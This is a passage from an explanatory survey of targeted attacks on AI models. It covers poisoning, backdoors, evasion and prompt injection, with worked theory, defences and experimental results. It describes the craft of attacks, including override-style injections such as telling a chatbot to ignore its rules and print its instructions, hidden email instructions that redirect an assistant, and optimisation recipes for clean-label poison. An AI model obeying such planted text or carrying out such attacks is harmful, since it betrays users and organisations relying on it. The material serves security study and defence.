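# Targeted attacks on predictive and generative AI models: how they differ from broad attacks, who mounts them and how often

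## What makes an attack on an AI model targeted

An attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave through the data it learns from or the inputs it receives. Breaking into the computer that runs the model is ordinary hacking, which has its own literature. In a broad attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on many inputs or for anyone who uses it, and almost any failure will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular result, on one input or against one victim, and wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time. For example, a vandal who makes a company's spam filter so erratic that the staff switch it off has carried out a broad attack. If a contractor instead gets the filter to mark a competitor's bid as spam, the attack is targeted, and quite possibly nobody at the company will notice.

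The models under attack are either predictive or generative. Predictive models, such as spam filters and face recognition systems, output a label, a score or a forecast. Generative models, such as chatbots, produce text, images or actions. An agent is a generative model with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats predictive and generative models separately, though several attacks work on both.

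### How the main attacks work

Poisoning means tampering with the training data, or with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, if a company retrains its spam filter every week on the mail its staff have received, anyone who can email the company can add to the training data. Over time, an attacker can send messages that train the filter to misclassify mail. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

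In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a spammer might replace the words in an advert that reveal it as spam with rarer synonyms until the message gets through the filter. Changes to an image can be too faint for a person to see, because the attacker can search for a small change that alters the model's answer.

A language model receives its instructions and its reading material through the same channel, so words in the material can act as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules and print its confidential instructions, and the chatbot does so.

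In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read while it works for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message might contain a line directing the assistant to forward the rest to a stranger. The user is harmed despite having done nothing unusual, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the user is often the injured party in these attacks.

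### Three choices behind one word

"Targeted" can mean that the attacker has chosen a specific outcome (such as a label or recommendation), a specific input (such as a face or question) or a specific victim (such as a person or company). People who write about attacks on AI use the word in all three senses, often without saying which they mean.

Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. The wearer can use them either to go unrecognised, which requires only a wrong answer from the model, or to pass as another person, which requires one particular wrong answer. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, y the correct answer and δ the change the attacker makes. An attacker with no preferred outcome needs a small δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. An attacker with a preferred outcome t, where t ≠ y, needs f(x + δ) = t. Every δ that satisfies the second condition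 also satisfies the first, but the reverse is usually false. The two conditions are identical if the model has only two labels, because there is then only one possible wrong answer.

The input and the victim are harder to separate, at least for predictive models. An attacker who targets one person through a face recognition system targets photographs of that person's face, so choosing the victim amounts to choosing the inputs. The two are easier to separate with generative assistants, because an attacker can plant text in one person's inbox or in the memory that the assistant keeps about that person. Two people can then ask the same assistant the same question and get different answers.

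### The specificity axis

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the usual way of describing how narrowly an attack aims. It sorts attacks along three axes. The first, influence, is whether the attacker affects training or only probes the finished model. The second, security violation, is whether the attack lets harmful inputs through (integrity) or makes the system unusable (availability). The third, specificity, is a continuous spectrum from targeted attacks, which aim at a particular data point or a small set of them, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any error of the right kind will do.

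Their running example was an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic for break-ins. A targeted attacker needs one specific intrusion to get through, while an indiscriminate attacker is content with any. Their table of attacks also lists making the system unusable "for one person or service" as targeted, so the term covered chosen victims as well as chosen inputs from the beginning.

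*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines specificity more exactly by treating an attack as a game with costs. Each input x, with its true label y and the model's label f(x), carries a cost C(x, f(x), y) to the defender, and the attacker tries to make the sum of these costs large. The security violation determines which mistakes have high costs, and specificity determines how those costs are distributed across inputs. A targeted attack concentrates them on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads them over a wide range.

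The same technique can serve a targeted or an indiscriminate attack. In one hypothetical attack described by Barreno and colleagues, a spammer rearranges the words of a planned advert into an innocent message and sends that message first, so that a filter which only counts words learns to trust them. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs one particular advert to pass, and indiscriminate if the spammer has dozens of variants and needs any one of them to pass. In another, a spammer forges a person's address as the sender of a huge mailing, and the bounces and angry replies swamp that person's inbox. Although this attack can single out a person, Barreno and colleagues concede that it makes no sense to call it targeted at particular messages, since it buries every message in the inbox.

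The axis did not include the outcome the attacker wanted. The 2010 analysis dealt with only two labels, harmful and benign, so the security-violation axis already covered the direction of the error. With more labels, that axis no longer shows which wrong class the attacker wants, so *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) added a separate property called error specificity. An error is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and generic if any wrong class will do. *Wild Patterns* (2017) makes the same distinction and warns in a footnote that using "targeted" for the choice of wrong class can be confused with the older meaning.

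The warning did not settle the matter. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) uses "adversarial specificity" for the outcome alone.

### How NIST uses the word

The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in both senses. When Vassilev and colleagues write about poisoning, the word refers to the inputs. Availability poisoning degrades the model on nearly all inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its prediction on a few chosen samples. Backdoor poisoning changes its prediction on any sample that contains the trigger. It requires more of the attacker, who must control some training data to plant the behaviour and then control an input to activate it. Here they follow *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning whose main table has separate columns for sample-specific and error-specific goals.

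For evasion attacks, NIST uses "targeted" to describe the outcome. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker chooses the class that the model will output, while in an untargeted one the attacker accepts any incorrect class. Someone who alters one photograph of one politician just to make the software misclassify it has therefore carried out an untargeted attack in NIST's terms. This convention is sensible within evasion research but is a poor basis for comparing evasion with poisoning.

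There is no separate term for choosing a victim. An "availability" attack on a generative model is also not necessarily broad. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make a chatbot useless, and others that block a single function such as web search.

### What the attacker has to know

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs through the ordinary interface and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues treat white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case, and call black-box attacks the most practical. The categories overlap somewhat, because an attacker with only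 black-box access can train a substitute model, design a white-box attack on it, and then try that attack on the real model.

Besides knowledge of the model, a targeted attacker may need knowledge of the victim, which the white-box and black-box scale does not cover. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues compared two ways of poisoning SpamBayes, a popular filter, so that it would block legitimate mail. Their dictionary attack used spam containing an entire English word list of 98,568 words. It ruins the filter for all mail, and the attacker needs to know only what language the victim writes in. Their focused attack used the words of the one email the attacker wanted to block. The attacker must therefore guess what that email contains, such as the names of competing firms and of their products and employees.

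When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each target email, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets tested. The attacker still needed some idea of what the victim was about to receive.

### Six attacks on one inbox

The table classifies six hypothetical attacks by the three choices. The first three are on a spam filter, and the last three are on an assistant that reads a person's email and answers questions about it.

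| Attack | Chosen outcome? | Chosen input? | Chosen victim? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send spam full of ordinary words to every organisation that uses a popular filter, until people switch the filter off | No | No | No | Broad |
| Send one buyer spam full of a rival's company and product names, so that the buyer's filter hides the rival's bid | Yes | Yes, the bid | Yes, the buyer and the rival | Highly targeted |
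| Plant a trigger phrase in a filter that many companies download, so that any message with the phrase gets through | Yes | In part, any message with the phrase | No | Targeted |
| Hide an instruction in a mass mailing, so that any assistant that reads it recommends one brand | Yes | No | No | Broad, with a chosen outcome |
| Send one manager an email that leaves her assistant unable to answer anything | No | No | Yes | Broad, against one victim |
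| Send one clerk an email that makes his assistant give a false account number when he asks about a certain supplier | Yes | Yes, the question | Yes, the clerk | Highly targeted |

An attack counts as targeted when the attacker chooses the outcome and limits it to particular inputs or victims, while the model otherwise behaves normally. It counts as highly targeted when the limit is one input or a handful of inputs, or a single person or organisation. The clearest case is an attack that fixes the outcome, the input and the victim, as in the false account number example.

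This is stricter than the original axis. Barreno and colleagues would have counted the attack that broke the manager's assistant as targeted, since it makes the system unusable for one person. But she will know within minutes that something is wrong, so the attack is more like vandalism than like the contractor's quiet removal of a bid.

### Cases that do not fit neatly

Backdoors are the hardest attacks to classify as targeted or broad, because anyone who produces the trigger pattern sets off the behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues mention face recognition systems that researchers poisoned so that sunglasses or earrings served as the trigger, and many people wear sunglasses. If the trigger is an obscure string that only the attacker knows, the attacker decides when to use it, so the backdoor is highly targeted even though every copy of the model contains it. If the trigger is a company's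 name, the backdoor affects every user who asks about that company. The attacker hasn't chosen those users individually, though the company may well be the intended victim.

NIST's categories of targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks overlap. Vassilev and colleagues define backdoors by their triggers, but one of their examples of targeted poisoning is a generative model that produces degenerate answers to queries containing a trigger word.

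Some poisoning attacks aim at a group rather than a point. The attacker picks a subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features, and corrupts the model's predictions for everyone in it. With a chosen outcome this is targeted, but how highly depends on the size of the group, and there is no natural place to draw the line. (This is the practical meaning of calling specificity a spectrum.)

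A web page might contain a hidden instruction that promotes one product to every AI agent that visits. The seller has chosen a specific outcome but not whose agents to influence, so apart from the outcome, the attack is broad and belongs with the mass mailing in the table. A page about running shoes will mostly attract agents shopping for running shoes, which narrows the inputs a little but doesn't single out any buyer. The number of hidden web instructions counted as targeted attacks will depend heavily on whether such pages are included.

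Direct prompting creates the opposite problem, because the definition covers too much of it. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot, getting it to produce something its developer forbade, has usually chosen both the question and the kind of answer. Read literally, the definition would make nearly every jailbreak highly targeted, and the term would no longer distinguish targeted attacks from broad ones. Because these attackers are working in their own conversations, it is better to leave direct prompting out of the comparison unless it affects someone else.

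## What theory predicts about the cost and visibility of targeted attacks

In theory, an evasion attack is harder if it must produce one particular wrong answer, but a poisoning attack is easier and much less visible if it targets a single input. Whether an attacker would bother depends partly on money, since effort spent on one victim pays off only through that victim.

### Altering an input

Suppose the size of a change δ is some number, such as the largest shift in any pixel's brightness. For an input x with correct label y, let s(t) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model output label t, and let s(any) be the size of the smallest change that makes it output any wrong label. Every wrong answer is some particular label, so

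s(any) = the minimum of s(t) over all labels t ≠ y.

The smallest targeted change is therefore never smaller than the smallest untargeted one. For example, suppose a model reads a 50 km/h sign correctly, and the smallest change that turns its answer into "80 km/h" has size 2, "30 km/h" takes size 3, and "stop" takes size 9. An attacker who wants any misreading needs a change of size 2, while one who wants "stop" needs a change of size 9. An attacker who wants "80 km/h" also needs only size 2, because a targeted attack requires no larger change when the target is the nearest wrong label.

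The same reasoning applies to success rates. If the change to the input can't exceed a fixed size, the best untargeted attack works on at least as many inputs as the best targeted attack. The difference depends on the model, and only experiments can measure it.

The inequality applies to the smallest change that exists, which the attacker may never find. A good search for one label can find a smaller change than a bad search for any label. An attacker with black-box access may also care more about the number of queries than about the size of the change. Size is often a poor measure of how well a change preserves what the attacker needs. A spammer who swaps words for synonyms needs the message to still work as an advert, and one badly chosen synonym can harm it more than ten good ones.

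### Poisoning the training data

A poisoner usually has no direct control over the finished model, because the outcome depends on how training responds to the added samples. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels. Let D be the clean training data, P the samples the attacker adds, and ℓ the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. The victim's training produces

θ(P) = the weights θ that minimise ℓ(D ∪ P, θ).

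The attacker, who can add at most m samples, looks for

the set P, with |P| ≤ m, that maximises G(θ(P)),

where G measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's purpose. To evaluate one candidate P exactly, the attacker has to train a whole model on it, so practical attacks take shortcuts. The simplest is to copy realistic samples and give them the wrong label. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, also timed two ways of refining such samples against a small image model. One estimates how each sample would affect the fully trained model, and it took 5.4 hours on average. The other looks only one training step ahead and took about 40 seconds.

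The measure of G has two parts. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the inputs the attacker targets, and collateral damage is the rise on all other inputs. A targeted attack needs high target damage and almost no collateral damage. If the attacker targets every possible input, the attack is availability poisoning, and there are no other inputs on which to measure collateral damage.

A toy example shows why the narrower attack usually requires changing less data. Suppose a training set has 10,000 correctly labeled samples, 100 for each of 100 kinds, and the model predicts the most common label for each kind. The attacker must relabel 51 samples (0.51% of the data) to flip the prediction for one kind, and 5,100 samples (51%) to flip the predictions for every kind.

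Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, use the same idea in a proof about d coins, each with its own unknown bias. The attacker can corrupt a share η of all the recorded tosses and knows which coin the model must predict. By corrupting only that coin's tosses, the attacker can corrupt a share of roughly dη of them. In the toy example d is 100, so corrupting 0.51% of the data corrupts 51% of the relevant samples.

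A real model's prediction for one input also depends on what it learned from others. Even in the coin problem, a learning algorithm could use the other coins to guess the target's bias, so Chornomaz and colleagues had to make the biases independent for their proof to work. With real data, similar inputs can protect a target, because the attacker also has to overcome their influence. They can also expose the attack, because changing the prediction for the target may change theirs.

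Targeting a single prediction doesn't always let an attacker use less poison. Any poison that makes a model wrong about everything also makes it wrong about the target, so spoiling one prediction never takes more poison than spoiling them all, unless the model must also stay normal on everything else. That requirement can make the attack impossible. If a model separates two classes with a straight line and the target sits deep among others of its class, no amount of poison can move the line past the target without also misclassifying many of its neighbours. The research that Jagielski and colleagues review does point to a large saving in practice, with availability attacks typically poisoning 10% or 20% of the training data and attacks on a single target using around 50 samples.

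The contrast with evasion has a lot to do with the two senses of "targeted". Accepting fewer outcomes never makes an attack easier, but attacking fewer inputs usually does. In both poisoning and evasion, insisting on one particular wrong label is at least as hard as accepting any wrong label. A single change δ that has to fool a model on a thousand images must be at least as large as the smallest one that works on the first image alone.

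### Why accuracy checks miss it

Suppose a company tests its model on 10,000 labelled inputs, and the model would normally get 95% of them right. A targeted attack turns 5 of the correct predictions into wrong ones. Measured accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, to 94.95%. The standard error of the measurement, meaning the typical variation from one random test set to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points.

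The drop in accuracy is less than a quarter of one standard error. The attack would have to spoil about 44 predictions to lower accuracy by two standard errors. The company would need about 760,000 labelled inputs to detect a drop of 0.05 percentage points by the same standard.

Even this favors the company, because it assumes that the altered predictions appear in the test set. An attacker who wants to hide one bid from one buyer will alter the prediction for an email that nobody has written yet. The test set cannot contain that email, so the measured drop may be exactly zero.

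The calculation assumes that the company has only an accuracy figure to judge by. If it has an older model that it trusts, it can run both models on the same 10,000 inputs and look at each disagreement, which removes most of the sampling noise. This check is better but still not very good, because two untampered training runs also disagree on some inputs, so the five altered predictions will be mixed in with harmless differences. A company whose data were poisoned from the start won't have a clean model to compare with.

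Attacks on a group are easier to see if someone measures accuracy on that group. Suppose the attacker picks a group that makes up 1% of the test set, or 100 inputs, and accuracy on it falls from 95% to 45%. Overall accuracy drops by half a point, a little over two standard errors, which an engineer might attribute to chance. Within the group, the drop is 50 points and the standard error is about 2, so the drop is too large to attribute to chance. But the engineer has to know which of the many possible groups to check.

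Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, start from the same problem, that a targeted attack leaves no trace in the overall distribution of results. They propose that defenders use only information from clean models to predict which inputs are easiest to poison, and protect those first. This seems sensible if the attacker can choose an easy target, but it helps less if the attacker is set on one person's loan application or face, regardless of how easy it is to poison.

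### Groups that are hard to protect

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learning algorithms can't be defended by algorithmic means. They assume that the data are a mixture of k separate groups and that the algorithm makes its decisions group by group. For any training set of n samples, some attack of at most n/k samples then makes the algorithm return its original model less than half the time.

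If n samples are divided into k groups, the smallest group contains at most n/k of them. The attacker adds the same number of samples from that group with the opposite label. The algorithm then has as much evidence for the wrong answer as for the right one, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. With 50,000 samples and 500 groups, 100 poisoned samples are enough, or 0.2% of the original data.

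The assumption that a model decides group by group holds for nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training samples, and for some linear models. For neural networks, only some empirical evidence supports it. Jagielski and colleagues found in their experiments that some groups were hard to attack. Even when they added two poisoned samples for every genuine one in the group, accuracy on the group never fell to zero, so real networks evidently don't follow the assumption exactly.

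The result also rules out only defences with no human input. Someone who checks a sample of the group's labels by hand has information that the algorithm lacks and could use it to settle the tie, so "impossible to defend" is too strong for a company that can inspect its data. The bound of n/k also applies to the smallest group. By the same reasoning, an attacker who wants to spoil predictions for a large group would have to match many more genuine samples.

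### What the attacker gains by knowing the target

Learning theory usually assumes that the training data are independent of the question the model will later have to answer. A targeted poisoner breaks this assumption by choosing the poison based on that question. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) examines when learning is still possible against an attacker who sees the training set and the target and can replace b of the m training samples. Learning counts as possible if, with enough data, the algorithm will very probably reach any chosen error rate, assuming that some rule in the class it learns from fits the clean data perfectly.

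If b's share of the data shrinks toward zero as m grows, as it does when b = √m, anything learnable without the attacker is still learnable. But if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, the expected error on some problems can rise to one.

Part of the proof shows how far the theory is from practice. The defender trains on a small random selection of √(m/b) samples, where m is the total number of training samples and b is the number poisoned, so the selection probably contains no poison. With a million training samples and 1,000 poisoned ones, the defender trains on about 32 samples and discards more than 99.99% of the data. The chance that any of the 32 is poisoned is at most about 3%. As m goes to infinity, the selection becomes large enough to learn from, but real training sets are finite. This version also fails if the attacker can predict the random selection,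 in which case Gao and colleagues use a vote among many models instead.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, work out the lowest achievable error when the attacker controls a fixed share η of the data. It depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. If one of those rules is perfect on clean data, the lowest achievable error is dη, up to a constant factor. With d = 100 and η = 0.1%, that is around 10%.

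This 10% is the share of inputs that an attacker could successfully target one at a time, using a new poisoned training set for each. It therefore indicates how many people could be victims, but doesn't imply that one attack would hit them all.

The guarantees are weaker when no available rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can then force any algorithm without randomness to at least double the error of the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same result as an error close to one. The two descriptions are compatible if the best rule is already wrong nearly half the time. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that randomness can reduce the extra error to about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can do much better.

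These formulas show how the danger grows with d and η, but they are nearly useless for estimating the risk to an actual model. With d = 100 and η = 0.01%, √(dη) is 10%. After including the constants from the proofs, the guaranteed minimum damage is about 0.3%, and the maximum is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The formulas are even less useful for neural networks. A network that can fit any labelling of its n training inputs has d of at least n, so a single poisoned sample, for which η = 1/n, already makes dη at least 1.

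Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding exactly how many altered labels it would take to flip a given prediction is NP-complete, even for linear models. Defenders therefore probably have no method that is fast in every case. The researchers instead compute lower and upper bounds on this number.

### Guarantees from a vote

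A defender who changes how the model is trained can get a guarantee for each prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k separate parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's contents, so adding new samples doesn't move the others. Each inserted or deleted sample therefore affects only one part and at most one vote.

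Suppose 50 models vote on whether an email is spam, and the result is 32 to 18 for "legitimate". The lead is 14 votes. Each vote that switches sides narrows the lead by 2, so seven switches produce a tie at 25 to 25. If "legitimate" wins ties, the prediction will survive any seven insertions or deletions, and if "spam" wins ties, it will survive any six. The formula is

certified number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

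after adding one vote to the runner-up if it would win a tie. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. A certificate of seven therefore covers only three altered samples.

The guarantee is a minimum and holds against every possible attack of that size, including those not yet invented. Flipping the vote may take many more samples than this minimum, because the attacker would have to place samples in seven different parts and change the vote of each part's model.

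Splitting the training data this way lowers accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 parts, while ordinary networks score well above 90%. Half of the test images were both correctly classified and safe against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, and the number of changes that half of the images could withstand fell to five, because the weakened models' predictions no longer agreed. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, accuracy was still 96%, and half of the test images were safe against 448 changes.

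*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a general explanation for this difference.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, if a model needs n clean samples to learn the answer for some input, then a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. An attacker therefore needs more poisoned samples to change the answer for a familiar, easy input than for a rare or difficult one. If the conjecture is true, taking a vote among several models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model needs as little data as possible to learn.

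This also explains why voting doesn't contradict the impossibility result. A group with only 100 genuine samples contributes about two samples to each of 50 parts, which is hardly enough for any model to learn from. The vote on such a group will be close or wrong, and the certificate will be small or worthless.

Certificates depend on assumptions about what the attacker can change. Levine and Feizi raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 392 changes, at 89% accuracy, by assuming that the attacker can change labels but not images. This assumption would suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them, but not one that collects both images and labels from the web. Certificates based on voting can also cover backdoors, although *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger does nothing unless the attacker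 has also poisoned some training data.

More recent research has made these defenses somewhat less demanding. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the individual models to get stronger guarantees from far fewer parts, though only against changed labels and only for sufficiently wide networks. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to generated text. It also tests a vote of 20 models against an actual attack on 10% of the preference data, the examples that teach a model which answers people like. In one test on a small language model, with Starbucks as the target, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against a single model and under 2% of the time against the vote. As expected, the vote did much better against that attack than its worst-case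 guarantee.

### What a victim has to be worth

The mathematics above leaves out the cost of the attacker's labor. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) set out to explain why so few internet users were harmed each year although many neglected basic precautions. He distinguished scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so they must choose victims who are worth more than average.

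A targeted attack pays only if the chance of success p times the victim's value V is at least the cost per attempt c, so the break-even value is c/p.

In an example with invented numbers, a mass mailing to a million people costs $1,000. One in 10,000 falls for it, and these 100 victims lose $50 each, so the attacker makes a profit of $4,000. A targeted attacker instead spends $200 researching and writing to each person, and succeeds one time in ten. To break even, this attacker needs each success to bring in $2,000. Against the people in the mass mailing, who are worth only $50 each, the targeted attacker would lose an average of $195 per attempt, despite a success rate a thousand times higher.

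If automation cuts the cost per person a hundredfold, to $2, the break-even value falls to $20, and people worth $50 to an attacker become profitable targets.

| Invented scenario | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Break-even value of a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work done by hand | $200 | 10% | $2,000 |
| All work automated | $2 | 10% | $20 |
| All work automated, but victims grow warier | $2 | 3% | $67 |
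| $150 of the work automated, $50 still done by hand | $51.50 | 10% | $515 |

The hundredfold cut illustrates the calculation and is not an estimate of how much AI has reduced attackers' costs. The last two rows show how heavily the conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the success rate falls to 3%, attacking people worth $50 becomes unprofitable again. If a quarter of the original work still needs a person, perhaps to move the stolen money, the break-even value falls only about fourfold.

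Cheaper attacks can still greatly enlarge the pool of victims, because value is so unevenly spread. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the example that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. Suppose the share of people worth more than V is proportional to V^(−a), a common model of such distributions. If the break-even value falls a hundredfold, the number of worthwhile victims is multiplied by 100^a, which is 100 if a = 1 and 1,000 if a = 1.5, as long as the formula still holds at the lower values.

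The value also has to be visible, because an attacker who can't tell rich victims from poor ones pays to research everyone and recovers the money from very few. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing a dog's name will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. This argument depends on lookups being expensive, and an agent might be able to search public posts for pets' names cheaply.

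Herley's argument assumes that attackers want money and will stop if they lose it. A government that wants to mislead one ministry's assistant doesn't need the operation to pay for itself, and neither does someone with a grudge against a former employer. For these attackers, c still limits how many people they can target, but there is no break-even value in dollars. His argument therefore predicts the behaviour of criminals much better than that of spies.

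It also assumes that an attack is either scalable or targeted, but an attack on a shared AI model can be partly both. To plant a false account number in one clerk's assistant, the attacker must find out which supplier the clerk deals with, so each victim takes separate effort, as Herley describes. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model that thousands of companies download does that work only once, however many install the model, and can decide later whose inputs will contain the trigger. Getting the trigger in front of a particular victim's model may still take some work, but less than planting the backdoor did.

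## Experiments with poisoned training data

Experiments support the theory that narrow poisoning takes little data. Researchers have changed a model's answer about one photograph by adding a single image to the training data, and have planted a backdoor in a language model by adding 250 documents. But in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, which a real attacker may not be able to do.

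### Correctly labelled images that change one prediction

The simplest way to make a model misjudge one photograph is to add that photograph to the training data with the wrong label, but anyone who checks the labels will notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image has the label an honest person would give it, so the attacker can post the images online and let the victim collect and label them.

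In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) poisoned training data with a method called feature collision. The early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into a list of numbers, called features, which summarise what the picture shows. The last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those features. Two pictures that look different to a person can have almost the same features.

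Suppose the attacker wants the model to label one particular photo of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary photo of a dog, b, and searches for an image p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where f gives an image's features. The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, with β setting the balance. A person who sees p will label it "dog". When the victim trains on p, the boundary shifts to put p on the dog side, and the fish photo, which has nearly the same features, goes with it. The attacker never has to alter the fish photo.

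The attack worked every time when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network that someone else had trained, a common shortcut called transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poisoned image among about 1,800 clean ones. Accuracy on the other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The setup favoured the attacker, who knew the network's weights. The last layer also had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit any label to any image. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate isn't possible in general.

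A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained every layer, because the early layers learned to tell it apart from the target. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisoned images from 50 different photos and overlaid a faint copy of the target on each. Against a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this gave the target the attacker's chosen label in about 60% of trials. In another test, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the ones that the model had been least sure about. (This fits the lethal dose conjecture, which says that difficult inputs take less poison.)

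### Steering the training steps

Feature collision works poorly if the victim trains a network from scratch, because the features keep changing during training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the training steps instead. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way.

Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target photo when it carries the attacker's wrong label, and let g_p be the summed gradient on the poisoned images with their correct labels. A training step of size α on the poisoned images changes the weights by −αg_p. To a first approximation, it changes the attacker's loss by

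−α (g_t · g_p).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative and the attacker's loss falls. The victim's ordinary training on correctly labelled images then also teaches the model to misclassify the target.

To make the poison, the attacker takes a network that is already trained and picks a small share of the training images from the class that the target should end up in. The attacker then adjusts their pixels, within a limit such as 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, to maximise the cosine similarity

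(g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

This measure compares only the gradients' directions, because their lengths vary too much during training to match. The attacker repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained networks of a standard design, ResNet-18, from scratch. The networks gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time, averaged over ten targets and eight networks for each. Feature collision succeeded about 1% of the time in the same test. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels succeeded 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

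The success rate depended a lot on what the attacker knew about the victim's training. In one test on CIFAR-10, it fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images, which is standard practice. It rose back to 91% when the attacker allowed for the cropping and flipping while making the poison. On a separate benchmark with fainter changes to the images, poison made with ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time against that design but 8% against another, VGG11. Making the poison with six networks of three designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

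Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without showing the customer how. The model ranked the attacker's label first in one run out of five and in the top five in every run. The test used a single target and larger changes to the images than the main experiments. These results are for image classifiers from 2018 to 2020 and don't show how often such an attack would work on a current model.

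### Whole groups, and triggers

An attacker who wants to harm a group of people can't list every photo or record of them in advance, so the error has to spread to new inputs. In the subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker gathers data that resemble the victim's and divides them into groups, either by recorded traits such as education, race and gender, or by training a substitute model and clustering the data by their features. The attacker then gives members of one group the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

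In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images, 126 poisoned training points raised the error rate on one group of images to 74%, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same. In a set of face photographs, 29 poisoned points raised the error rate on one group by 50 percentage points.

On census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, Jagielski and colleagues added one poisoned record for each genuine member of the group they were attacking. Error rose by 47 points in the worst-hit group, but by only 15 points on average across the ten worst-hit groups out of many. Doubling the number of poisoned records lowered the damage to the worst-hit group to 25 points, which suggests that the figures for single groups are noisy (they had between 10 and 100 members). *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger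 attacks on the same census data and still found that groups varied widely in how vulnerable they were. An attacker who doesn't mind which group suffers can therefore pick a vulnerable one, but an attacker who wants to harm a particular group may find it hard to do.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker marks the inputs, so the attack doesn't depend on the group. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small coloured square, to some training images and labels them all with the desired class. The model learns that the pattern predicts the label.

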